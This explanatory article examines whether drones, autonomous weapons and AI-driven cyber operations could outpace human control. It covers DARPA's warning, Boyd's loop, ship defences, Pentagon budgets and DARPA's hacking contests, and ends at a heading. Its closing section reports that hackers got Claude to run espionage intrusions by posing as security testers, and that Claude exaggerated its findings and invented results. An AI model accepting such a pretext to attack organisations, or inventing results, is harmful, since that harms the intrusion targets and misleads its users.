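# Unmanned systems, AI and cyber operations: can conflict outrun human control?

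## What did DARPA warn of, and where did the idea come from?

In May 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) warned that unmanned systems, artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations might together make future conflicts unfold in times "too short for humans to effectively manage" with the technology then available. If drones, targeting software and network attacks all act within seconds, commanders may give the initial orders but have no chance to correct or stop what follows.

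The statement is from Al Emondi, who managed DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3). It appears in *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a DARPA press release of 20 May 2019 that named the six organisations chosen to develop brain-machine interfaces for healthy soldiers. These devices carry signals between the brain and a computer. Emondi went on to propose them as a remedy that could keep commanders "meaningfully involved" in fast operations. DARPA suggested that a soldier wearing one might control a swarm of drones or an active cyber defence system.

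DARPA funds early, risky military research. The US government founded it in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of its offices, said at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that DARPA's core mission is to prevent strategic surprise and that it also tries to create surprises for others (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, transcript, 2024). He added that ideas there mostly come from the bottom up and that everyone works "on a clock", which forces turnover.

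Emondi was a DARPA programme manager, and he used the warning to argue for one programme. The press release contains no data on the speed of conflicts, no date by which they would become too fast, and no figure for "too short". Emondi said only that DARPA was preparing for a future in which this "may" happen. The warning is therefore best read as a hypothesis that a well-placed official thought justified four years of research funding.

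### Four claims in one sentence

Emondi's statement bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Unmanned systems, AI and cyber operations are each getting faster.
2. Combining them shortens conflicts.
3. People cannot manage conflicts that short with the technology they have.
4. New technology could restore people's role.

Faster machines do not necessarily make conflicts shorter. Two armies can trade very quick drone strikes for years. Whether people can "manage" the result depends on whether managing means approving every shot or choosing the goals and limits of an operation, which allows far more time. The proposed remedy, an interface that moves information between brain and computer more quickly, helps only if that transfer is what takes the time. It does less if people spend the time working out what is happening.

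An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, steered remotely or by its own software. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The two categories overlap, but a remotely piloted drone is unmanned without being autonomous, and a crewed ship can carry an autonomous weapon, such as a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles. A cyber operation uses computer access to spy on, disrupt or damage an adversary's systems, or to defend one's own.

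The central quantity is the decision window, the time between detecting an event and the last moment at which a response still works. Suppose sailors detect a drone 3 kilometres away, closing at 50 metres per second, so it will hit them in 60 seconds. Their gun needs 10 seconds to aim and fire, which leaves a decision window of 50 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to judge whether the drone is hostile has time to spare. If ten such drones arrive together, the window is still 50 seconds, but an officer who judges them one at a time will get through only two before it closes.

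The same ship illustrates the three positions a person can hold. An officer who must approve each shot is in the loop. An officer who watches the gun fire by itself and can stop it is on the loop. People are out of the loop when no one can intervene in time. An officer who has a stop button but only half a second to press it is therefore out of the loop, whatever the official procedure.

The length of a conflict also depends on what counts as a conflict. An engagement is one exchange of attack and defence, a campaign is a linked series of operations, and a war is the whole conflict up to its political end. The 50 seconds above refer to an engagement and give no indication of how long the war will last. Emondi spoke only of "conflicts", which could mean any of these, and the warning is much more alarming if it applies to wars than to engagements.

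### From Boyd's cycle to hyperwar

The belief that the quicker side wins is older than the technology in DARPA's warning. It is usually traced to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide and act. The cycle, often called the "OODA loop", recurs throughout the briefings Boyd collected in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the longest of which is *Patterns of Conflict*.

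That briefing's advice, put most plainly in a chart reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), is to operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's cycle. When one side acts, the other observes, interprets and responds, but by then the first side has moved again, so the response fits a situation that no longer exists. After several rounds, the slower side's picture of the battle no longer matches what is happening, and confusion and disorder follow.

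In this account, speed helps a side only if it is faster than its opponent, so each side has a motive to keep shortening its own cycle. Once sensors and weapons are quick, human deliberation is an obvious place to cut next. This competitive pressure is behind DARPA's worry, though Boyd himself saw speed as a means of wrecking the enemy's understanding. Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to criticise the use of machine learning in command, arguing that perception, emotion and rules of thumb all matter when a situation is new and uncertain. If that is right, an army that automates the cycle could complete it sooner but with a poorer understanding of the situation.

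Two years before Emondi's statement, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, published the essay "On Hyperwar" (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017). They predicted a kind of war in which people make almost none of the decisions in Boyd's cycle and responses become nearly instantaneous. The word "hyperwar" was already used in World War II, for a war with many theatres at once. Allen and Husain also argued that a human commander tires and can attend to only a few things at a time, while an army can copy software onto cheap hardware to make a great many decisions at once. A small force could then mass at one point, strike and scatter before a larger enemy reinforced. People would set broad goals and leave thousands of individual choices to machines.

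Allen and Husain illustrated this with two versions of a fictional attack on an American destroyer. In the first, set in 2018, intruders blind the ship's sensors and lock its defences, and a swarm of autonomous weapons then cripples it within minutes. In the second, set in 2027, an AI defence system blocks the intrusion in microseconds and alerts the crew that a physical attack is probably coming. The ship calls its crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, releases a counter-swarm with a sweep of the hand, and saves the ship, but there are casualties.

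The story was written to persuade, so it isn't evidence of how such a battle would go, but it does give a specific mechanism for DARPA's second claim. The cyber attack comes first because it delays detection, which uses up the crew's time to decide before the swarm arrives. Cyber operations and drones together are therefore worse for the defender than either alone. The story also includes a headset, as DARPA's press release later did, and a captain who personally authorises the main defence. But Allen and Husain's lesson is nearly the opposite of Emondi's. Their captain concludes that almost every point at which a human had to act had put the ship in danger.

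Both men had a commercial stake in this future. A follow-up essay for the U.S. Naval Institute the next year listed Husain as SparkCognition's chief executive and Allen as a board member. In it they shifted their emphasis, arguing that hyperwar's speed comes in almost equal parts from AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions, not from autonomous weapons alone. By December 2021 Allen was using "hyperwar" for any acceleration of conflict through advancing technology, according to a summary from the National Defense University. Most modern wars would meet that definition. Husain, writing for NDU Press (2021) a month earlier, had kept closer to the original idea that automation eventually minimises human control over most decisions, which is the only version relevant to the 2019 warning.

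### The battlefield singularity

A similar idea appeared in China before "On Hyperwar" was published. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, brought it to English readers. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. Past that point, commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command. Kania traced the term "battlefield singularity" to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College.

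Kania cautioned that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy at the time, and probably no consensus about removing people from decisions. Senior officers who habitually distrust their subordinates might welcome software as a way to bypass them, or they might be just as unwilling to hand authority to a machine. Kania thought an imminent move to full autonomy was unlikely, but noted that Chinese officers discussed the possibility more openly than it was discussed in official American policy.

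The Chinese version draws on the American one, so the two are not independent confirmations of the same trend. Kania found that PLA thinkers had borrowed Boyd's cycle and the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop, and had closely studied Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the 2000s. Deep Green was meant to predict how a battle might develop and generate options for a commander, so as to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". An American theory of speed thus reached Chinese military writing through a DARPA programme, and that writing then gave American analysts a reason to doubt whether they could risk keeping people in every decision.

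Beijing has since officially backed the wider programme. Stokes (2024) told a US commission on China that in 2020 it set a goal of speeding up "intelligentization", its term for building AI and other emerging technologies into the armed forces, by 2027. There are also records of what the PLA has sought to buy. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) accompanies a study of thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It is harder to establish what the resulting weapons can do, as Kania stressed in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020). In any case, a plan to buy AI is weak evidence that a singularity is near.

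Those who saw war accelerating did not all blame the same causes. The agenda for the National Academies' *Workshop Three, Part One*, an American expert meeting on faster military operations, listed widespread digitisation, large-scale sensing and faster technologies such as hypersonic weapons. A hypersonic missile leaves commanders less time to decide because it flies fast, with or without AI. They would therefore still face some of this pressure even if nobody built another autonomous weapon.

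### DARPA's own pursuit of speed

DARPA was also trying to build machines that outpace people. In 2016, its Cyber Grand Challenge set automated hacking systems against one another. The agency also wanted AI that could allocate radio frequencies more nimbly than a human, according to Breaking Defense's *Jammers, Not Terminators* (2016). DARPA's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, still called AI "quite fundamentally limited" and saw more promise for it in jamming and spoofing signals than in the messy physical world.

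Later documents were more direct. DARPA's offices publish office-wide calls, which are standing invitations to researchers that set out what the offices want to fund. In DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2024), the office responsible for computing and cyber research asked for cyber tools that "operate beyond the capacity or speed of humans". DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) repeated the aim in almost the same words under a heading that covered both offence and defence. In both calls, the office wanted the tools to be trustworthy as well as fast.

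None of this contradicts Emondi. If an attack on a network takes microseconds, only an automated defence can respond in time, and an agency founded to prevent surprise has good reason to build one. But Emondi described shrinking timelines as something that might happen to commanders, and the warning should be read knowing that DARPA's own funding could help shrink them. A rival that reads these calls has the same reason to hurry as any slower side in Boyd's theory.

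In May 2026 DARPA (2026) renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office. The call that followed in June, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), dropped the phrase about exceeding human speed. It instead seeks "an asymmetric advantage in cyberspace", and its aims include reducing the risk that machines act against human interests. The change does not show that DARPA has lost interest in speed, since a very fast cyber tool could easily provide such an advantage.

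## How much time do people have when weapons act on their own?

People facing fast weapons have from about a second to several minutes to affect the outcome. The time they have depends on how far away they detect the threat, how fast it moves, how many others arrive with it, and how much of the time their own equipment uses.

An engagement has five steps. A person or a machine has to detect the threat, identify it, decide what to do and pass on the order. Then the response has to take effect, which may mean waiting while an interceptor flies several kilometres. Rough human times for the five steps are:

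| Step | Typical human time |
|---|---|
| Detection | About a quarter of a second for an alert person expecting one signal; far longer on a long, dull watch |
| Identification | A second or two for something familiar; many seconds or minutes for something unfamiliar |
| Decision | About a second for a drilled choice; tens of seconds or more if someone has to weigh options |
| Order | Under a second to press a button; several seconds to speak; minutes to telephone through several headquarters |
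| Effect | None: the weapon's speed and the distance set this time |

People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light goes on. This figure is often quoted as "human reaction time", but little in combat resembles that task. Drivers take about a second and a half to brake for a surprise, even though they already know how to respond. Identification is usually the slow step. A radar operator who has watched a hundred airliners climb out of the same airport will recognise the next one almost at once, but may need minutes to make sense of an aircraft that follows a civilian route while descending towards the ship and ignoring the radio.

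The order can also take a long time. At the National Academies workshop on faster military operations, Lt. Gen. Clinton Hinote, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, complained that the parts of a joint force still communicated mostly by telephone. He said Project Convergence, a US Army experiment in which machines passed target data directly to one another, had shown that automation could make operations about ten times faster.

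Suppose an attack takes ten minutes: eight to relay information between headquarters, one for an officer to judge the target and one for the weapon to fly. If automation makes the relaying ten times faster, the attack takes 2 minutes 48 seconds, and the officer's share of that time rises from a tenth to more than a third. Anyone who wants another large saving will then try to shorten the officer's judgment.

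The Army argued that automation would give time back to decision-makers. Hinote wondered whether it would, and whether they would use the time well. The army in this example could give its officer seven extra minutes to think and still attack no later than it used to. It could instead attack seven minutes sooner, and probably will if the target is about to move or shoot.

### A missile over the horizon

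A ship's radar cannot see through the Earth, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it crosses the radar horizon. The distance to that horizon in kilometres is approximately

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly downwards and lets radar see a little farther than a straight line would. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, and the distance is about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31.

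The crew does not get all of this time. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm that the echo is a real object and the ship needs another 5 to launch an interceptor. The interceptor averages 600 metres per second and has to meet the missile at least 3 km away, so that wreckage does not hit the ship. Suppose also that the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether a shot has missed. These are round numbers for illustration, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values:

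| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to impact | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Decision window for a single shot | 67 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Decision window that leaves time for a second shot | 45 seconds | None |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision window for one shot to less than a fifth of its length, because the ship's own delays stay the same. Firing twice at the faster missile is impossible, because the crew would have to order the first shot about 20 seconds before the missile appeared.

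Twelve seconds is enough time only for an officer who has already concluded that anything flying so low and fast is hostile.

Raising the radar helps more than training people to react faster. Doubling the height of the mast adds about 25 seconds against the slower missile. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres could in principle detect either missile at 235 km, which is 13 minutes' flight at the lower speed and more than 4 at the higher one. Waves clutter the radar picture, and an enemy can jam the radar or shoot down the aircraft, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, the time people have to decide partly depends on where a navy puts its sensors, and a fleet that loses its radar aircraft loses most of that time.

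### Twenty drones in a minute

Small drones are much slower than missiles, but they can overwhelm an operator by arriving in large numbers. If twenty arrive within 60 seconds and each needs a separate 10-second decision, one operator can deal with six and has no time for the other fourteen.

A single operator would have to make a decision every 3 seconds to cover all twenty drones, which is enough time to confirm what the software proposes but hardly enough to check it. Four operators could keep to the original pace if they had a way to avoid working on the same drone. A single operator could also authorise the guns to fire on every small object that approaches from the sea during the next minute. That one decision takes 10 seconds and covers all twenty drones, but it also allows the guns to fire on any friendly drone returning from that direction.

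The same arithmetic applies to the side that sends the drones. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively the "fan-out", and estimate it like this:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it on course again. Together they determine the fan-out, which is the number of machines one operator can handle. If a drone can work unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/10, or six. If the drone could work unattended for five minutes, the fan-out would be 310/10, or 31.

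Six is the best case, because it assumes that the drones need help one after another in perfect rotation. In practice two will need it at the same moment, and one will have to wait, perhaps circling or flying on in the wrong direction. The operator also has to remember what each drone was doing before giving it a sensible instruction. Suppose remembering adds 5 seconds to each interaction, and each drone waits 10 seconds on average. Each interaction, including the wait, then takes 25 seconds instead of 10, and the fan-out is (50 + 25)/25, or three. If combat cuts the neglect time to 20 seconds, because the situation changes faster than the drones can cope with, the fan-out falls below two.

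A fan-out measured on a quiet test range is therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles one operator can control in battle. Operators can control many more by commanding groups instead of single vehicles, as they did when DARPA tested individual supervisors with large swarms. But an operator who gives one order to fifty drones has not looked at each drone's target.

### Ships that fire by themselves

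Navies have dealt with incoming missiles for decades by letting machines fire at them. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20 mm gun with its own radar, since 1980. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for objects approaching the ship, works out which are fast and close enough to be dangerous, aims, and fires about 75 rounds a second. It tracks both the target and its own bullets to correct its aim.

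The Phalanx gun is a last resort, with an effective range of roughly 1.5 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 5 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in less than 2. In January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. A sailor can order the gun to hold its fire, but 2 seconds is too short to do so unless the sailor was already worried about that target.

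Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, works at longer range and gives the crew more choice. It connects the ship's radar to its missiles, and the crew can require their approval for each launch. They can also write rules in advance, for example that a target must be flying below a certain height, above a certain speed and towards the ship, and must not answer the electronic signal that identifies friends. In the most automatic mode, Aegis fires at whatever meets the rules unless someone stops it. People still use judgement, but hours earlier, when they write the rules and decide the situation is dangerous enough to switch the mode on.

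Hinote made a similar point about software that ranks possible attacks. The commander's intent "will be enshrined in the algorithms", so commanders would probably have to train their own algorithms and spend much of their working time doing it. Hinote also saw a shift from people in the loop to people on the loop where a hit is almost certain, and was surprised by how little resistance the shift met.

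Both standby and automatic mode can go wrong. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The crew had known about the aircraft for many minutes but hadn't treated it as hostile, so identification failed at least as much as speed. In 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of decoy metal strips nearby. The gun fired at the decoys, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. In 2003 US Patriot batteries, which defend land targets against missiles, misidentified allied aircraft and shot them down.

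Ship defence is also unusually easy to automate, because almost anything that flies low and straight at a warship over open sea at 300 metres per second is a threat. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 reflects this by exempting supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. A gun that fires at anything approaching fast would be much harder to justify over a city with an airport.

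### Air Combat Evolution

Close-range air combat is just as quick, and human pilots have always managed it. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme aimed to find out whether pilots would trust software to fly for them. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in simulated dogfights. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights.

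The conditions favoured the software. It knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real sensor can guarantee, and it took head-on gun shots that the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. The result was good evidence that software with perfect information could aim and manoeuvre faster than a skilled person, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real fight.

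DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from colliding. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could have taken over but did not need to. The flights showed that software can handle such manoeuvres safely, but not whether it handles them better than a person, because DARPA did not disclose who won.

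A safety pilot can physically react within a second, but cannot judge in that time whether a strange manoeuvre is a mistake or a good idea. To be useful, the pilot has to notice trouble while it is still developing.

Under the programme's plan, software flies the aircraft while the pilot directs the wider battle. This makes sense because turning and aiming take fractions of a second, whereas the choice to enter the fight usually comes minutes earlier. Dogfighting software does not by itself take that choice away from people.

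### When the link fails

Much of the autonomy on the front line in Ukraine instead compensates for lost signals. In a September 2026 speech, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some small attack drones there now use computer vision to keep flying at their targets after losing satellite navigation or the radio link (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*).

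A pilot normally steers one of these drones by watching video it sends back by radio. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, and hills, trees and buildings block it as the drone descends. With the newer software, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the picture is still good. The drone then compares each new image with the last, keeps the target centred in its view and steers towards it.

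If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the target, it takes another 20 seconds to get there. That is long by the standards of ship defence, and a pilot with a working link who spotted a civilian would have time to turn the drone away. The lost link, rather than the drone's speed, prevents human control, because the pilot can no longer see the drone's video or steer it.

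Such a drone is not a fully autonomous weapon either, because a person chose the target and the software only finishes the attack. The distinction is less clear if the drone loses sight of the marked vehicle and locks on to a similar one instead. It no longer holds if the pilot sends the drone into an area where the link is already down and instructs it to find its own target.

Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. A person controls these drones the whole way, even though they are no slower than the others, so speed cannot be the reason for handing control to software. The cable does add weight, limit range and sometimes snag.

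American advisers had noticed both reasons for autonomy long before. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) said that unmanned systems could react faster than humans can. It also listed automatic return to base when communications are lost among the proven functions that the armed forces underused. The board, which advises the US defence secretary, warned that most American experience with unmanned systems came from places where nobody seriously challenged them, and told developers to prepare for jamming and cyber-attacks.

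Some systems are autonomous for neither of these reasons. DARPA's Defiant is a ship built to stay at sea for long periods with nobody aboard. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025) that its designers concentrated on making it easy to build and maintain. A ship that patrols for weeks needs software for reasons other than how slowly people think.

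The reason a weapon acts on its own determines the remedy. Better cables, radios or relay aircraft can give a pilot back control over a drone that has lost its link, but a sailor with 2 seconds to stop a gun needs earlier warning or better rules. DARPA's 2019 warning was about speed, so a count of autonomous weapons in service would not show that it is coming true, since many of them may exist because of jamming or a shortage of crews.

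### What the Pentagon is building

In the same September speech, Caine told American forces to assume they will be hunted by autonomous systems, jammed by enemies and tracked in real time. He said the advantage will go to the side that can "see first", and then understand, decide and act first, which is Boyd's theory again. He named AI and cyber capabilities as the main forces speeding up change in warfare.

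Hinote, a general from the same armed forces, was more careful at the National Academies workshop. Hinote pointed out that Boyd's cycle depends on feedback, which lets a commander see what an action did and adjust, and thought that getting this feedback could be worth some loss of speed. Hinote also warned that it would be dangerous to assume faster is always better, and that speed may not be the best way to defeat China. Richard Hallion, an adviser at the same event, suggested that the two views can be reconciled, because fast action at the lowest level may give senior leaders time to reflect. This is true in the missile example, because if the ship survives the first minute, its government has days to decide how to respond.

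*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, to be led by a four-star officer, on 30 September 2026. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in Dunya News' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI, drone capabilities* (2026). His remark resembles DARPA's warning but concerns a much slower process, the months or years the armed forces take to buy, use and improve drones. Bringing soldiers and engineers together could shorten that process without reducing the time anyone has to decide on a target. It could also put more autonomous weapons into service before operators have learned their limits.

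The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, although according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, already has a smaller organisation with almost the same name. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* described its purpose as countering cartel networks and responding to disasters.

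The funding is less certain than headlines suggested. Trimble reported in *Debrief* that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started with about $225 million. Together with another $20.6 billion for defence against drones, this accounts for the "over $74B" in the *FY2027 Budget Request* from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new secondary name.

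The total defence request combined $1.1 trillion in ordinary annual funding with $350 billion in "mandatory" funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Congress would have to provide the mandatory part through a separate budget bill. Much of the drone money seems to depend on that bill, since the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) included $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy. By late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress was "out of time" to pass such a bill, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026).

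Senators have proposed much less through the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* set aside $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress requires steady annual increases and can't be achieved with one-off funding. The $3 billion is still about 13 times the group's initial funding. American spending on autonomous weapons is therefore likely to rise steeply, but perhaps to a small fraction of the original request.

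### Fewer operators

Funding for drones does not automatically provide the people to run them. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) quotes a commentary by David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and the scholar Isaac Flanagan, who wrote that each continuous Predator patrol over the Middle East needed nearly 150 people. They said the shortage was of trained people and organisation, not aircraft. Counting all those people, the fan-out of a Predator operation, or the number of aircraft per person, was well below one.

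Several projects aim to increase the number of machines one person can direct. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, is running a contest to control drones with plain spoken or written commands, which would shorten the time an operator spends instructing them. A DARPA effort called Materials for Physical Compute in Untethered Robotics would put more of a robot's reasoning in its own body, so that it waits less for distant users or data centres and works longer without help. None of these projects would give the operator more time to judge a target, and having more machines to direct may leave less time for each.

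DARPA makes a stronger claim on its page for a third project, *DICE* (Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence): "Future conflicts will unfold at machine speed". Emondi had said only that this "may" happen.

In DICE, software agents would form teams and divide up a long mission without a central controller. DARPA wants them to carry on even if some agents fail, are taken over by an enemy, or go "rogue" and pursue their own goals. Controls inside each agent would keep it within its role and the commander's intent. The programme covers only simulations, and Winchell said that about 70% of DARPA's programmes miss their targets.

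DARPA wants to simulate as many as 100,000 agents at once by the final phase, according to The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents*. A single operator who spent 10 seconds on each agent would need more than eleven days without sleep to check them all once. People could control such a force only through the limits they built into it beforehand and their ability to stop all of it at once.

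## How fast are cyber operations when AI carries them out?

AI has cut much of the technical work in a cyber operation from days or weeks to hours. Cyberattacks often did their damage quickly long before AI, and the official decisions around an operation are still slow.

An operation usually has four stages. The times below are rough, because targets differ so much:

| Stage | What the attacker does | Typical time without AI |
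|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Looks for a flaw in the target's software or a careless setting | Minutes for a known flaw that nobody has fixed; weeks or months of expert work for a new one |
| Gaining access | Gets into a first computer | Minutes to months |
| Spreading | Moves on to the computers that matter | Days or weeks for people who want to stay hidden; minutes for software that copies itself |
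| Causing an effect | Steals, alters or shuts down something | Seconds to hours |

Before the attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015, the intruders spent months inside the networks of three power companies. They then hit all three within about half an hour and cut off some 225,000 customers. Malicious software can spread quickly even without AI. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a small program that copied itself from computer to computer, reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. It could infect only computers with the one flaw it relied on.

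AI speeds up cyber operations mainly by taking over slow work that used to require skilled people. Every target is different, so they had to work out what an unfamiliar system did, guess where it might break, try something, and start again when that failed.

### Machines against machines

In August 2016, seven computers competed in Las Vegas in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Each received unfamiliar programs with hidden flaws. It had to find and repair the flaws in its own copies, keep those copies running, and prove it could break into its rivals' copies. The machines' builders could not touch them during the contest. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

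Steven Walker, then DARPA's deputy director, concluded at a conference soon afterwards that cyber effects would no longer take months or days but were "going to be down to minutes and seconds", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He argued that the Pentagon could not defend its networks with large numbers of people and would have to automate. He still expected people to have a role, but imagined a smaller number of very capable people working with more capable machines.

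The contest supported only part of this. The programs ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for the event, far smaller than Windows or Linux. Mayhem then competed against human teams and finished last. Machines could attack and repair small programs without help, but good hackers were still better at it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software, including the core of the Linux operating system in its semifinal. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis by researchers from Georgia Tech and elsewhere, it was the largest competition yet for fully autonomous systems of this kind. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, noted that the rules prohibited human interaction.

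The organisers planted flaws in the software, and the competing systems had to find them and write patches, which are pieces of code that repair a flaw. The final covered 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives its results, and Fisher (2025), in *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, gives those of the semifinal:

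| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The teams' systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch in the final. They also found real flaws, which is more impressive because nobody had planted them. The systems produced 11 patches for these flaws.

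DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, counting as a task any single piece of successful work, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, and the seven teams found 72 different flaws, an average of about $5,000 per flaw. A single team would probably have paid less for each, because the total includes several teams finding the same flaws. Even $5,000 is modest, since companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

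The contest rewarded defence, but attackers also need to find flaws. Kathleen Fisher, who then ran the DARPA office responsible for cyber research, told a security conference that AI would make both attack and defence easier. In her slides, she described how the balance of power would shift as an open question.

### A spying campaign with few spies

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

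Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, Claude made several requests per second, and it worked on many targets at once, keeping track of each over several days. The hackers had got it to take part by posing as security professionals testing defences.

People still chose the targets. They also decided when to go from looking at a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic gave two examples of how the work divided:

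| Work | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and extracting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the short reviews went with the short tasks, the operator accounted for only 3 to 5% of the time. Removing the human approvals would therefore have barely sped up the campaign, unless Claude often sat idle waiting for someone to approve the next step. In the missile attack on a ship, by contrast, a few seconds of human judgment can take up all the time available for a decision.

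The approvals did limit how many intrusions one person could run at once. An operator who gives 5 minutes of attention after every 120 minutes of Claude's work has a fan-out of at most 125/5, or 25 intrusions, which is close to the whole target list. That operator would be in the loop for each stage of an attack but not for the thousands of individual actions within it, since nobody can check several requests per second.

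Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The account comes from one company, which could observe only the part of the campaign that used its model, but it is unusually specific about who decided what.

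Claude took a few hours to complete each stage of the campaign, while Anthropic's investigators took ten days to map its full extent, though they banned accounts as they went. This difference is a stronger reason to speed up defence than the hackers' peak rate of requests.

### The British test

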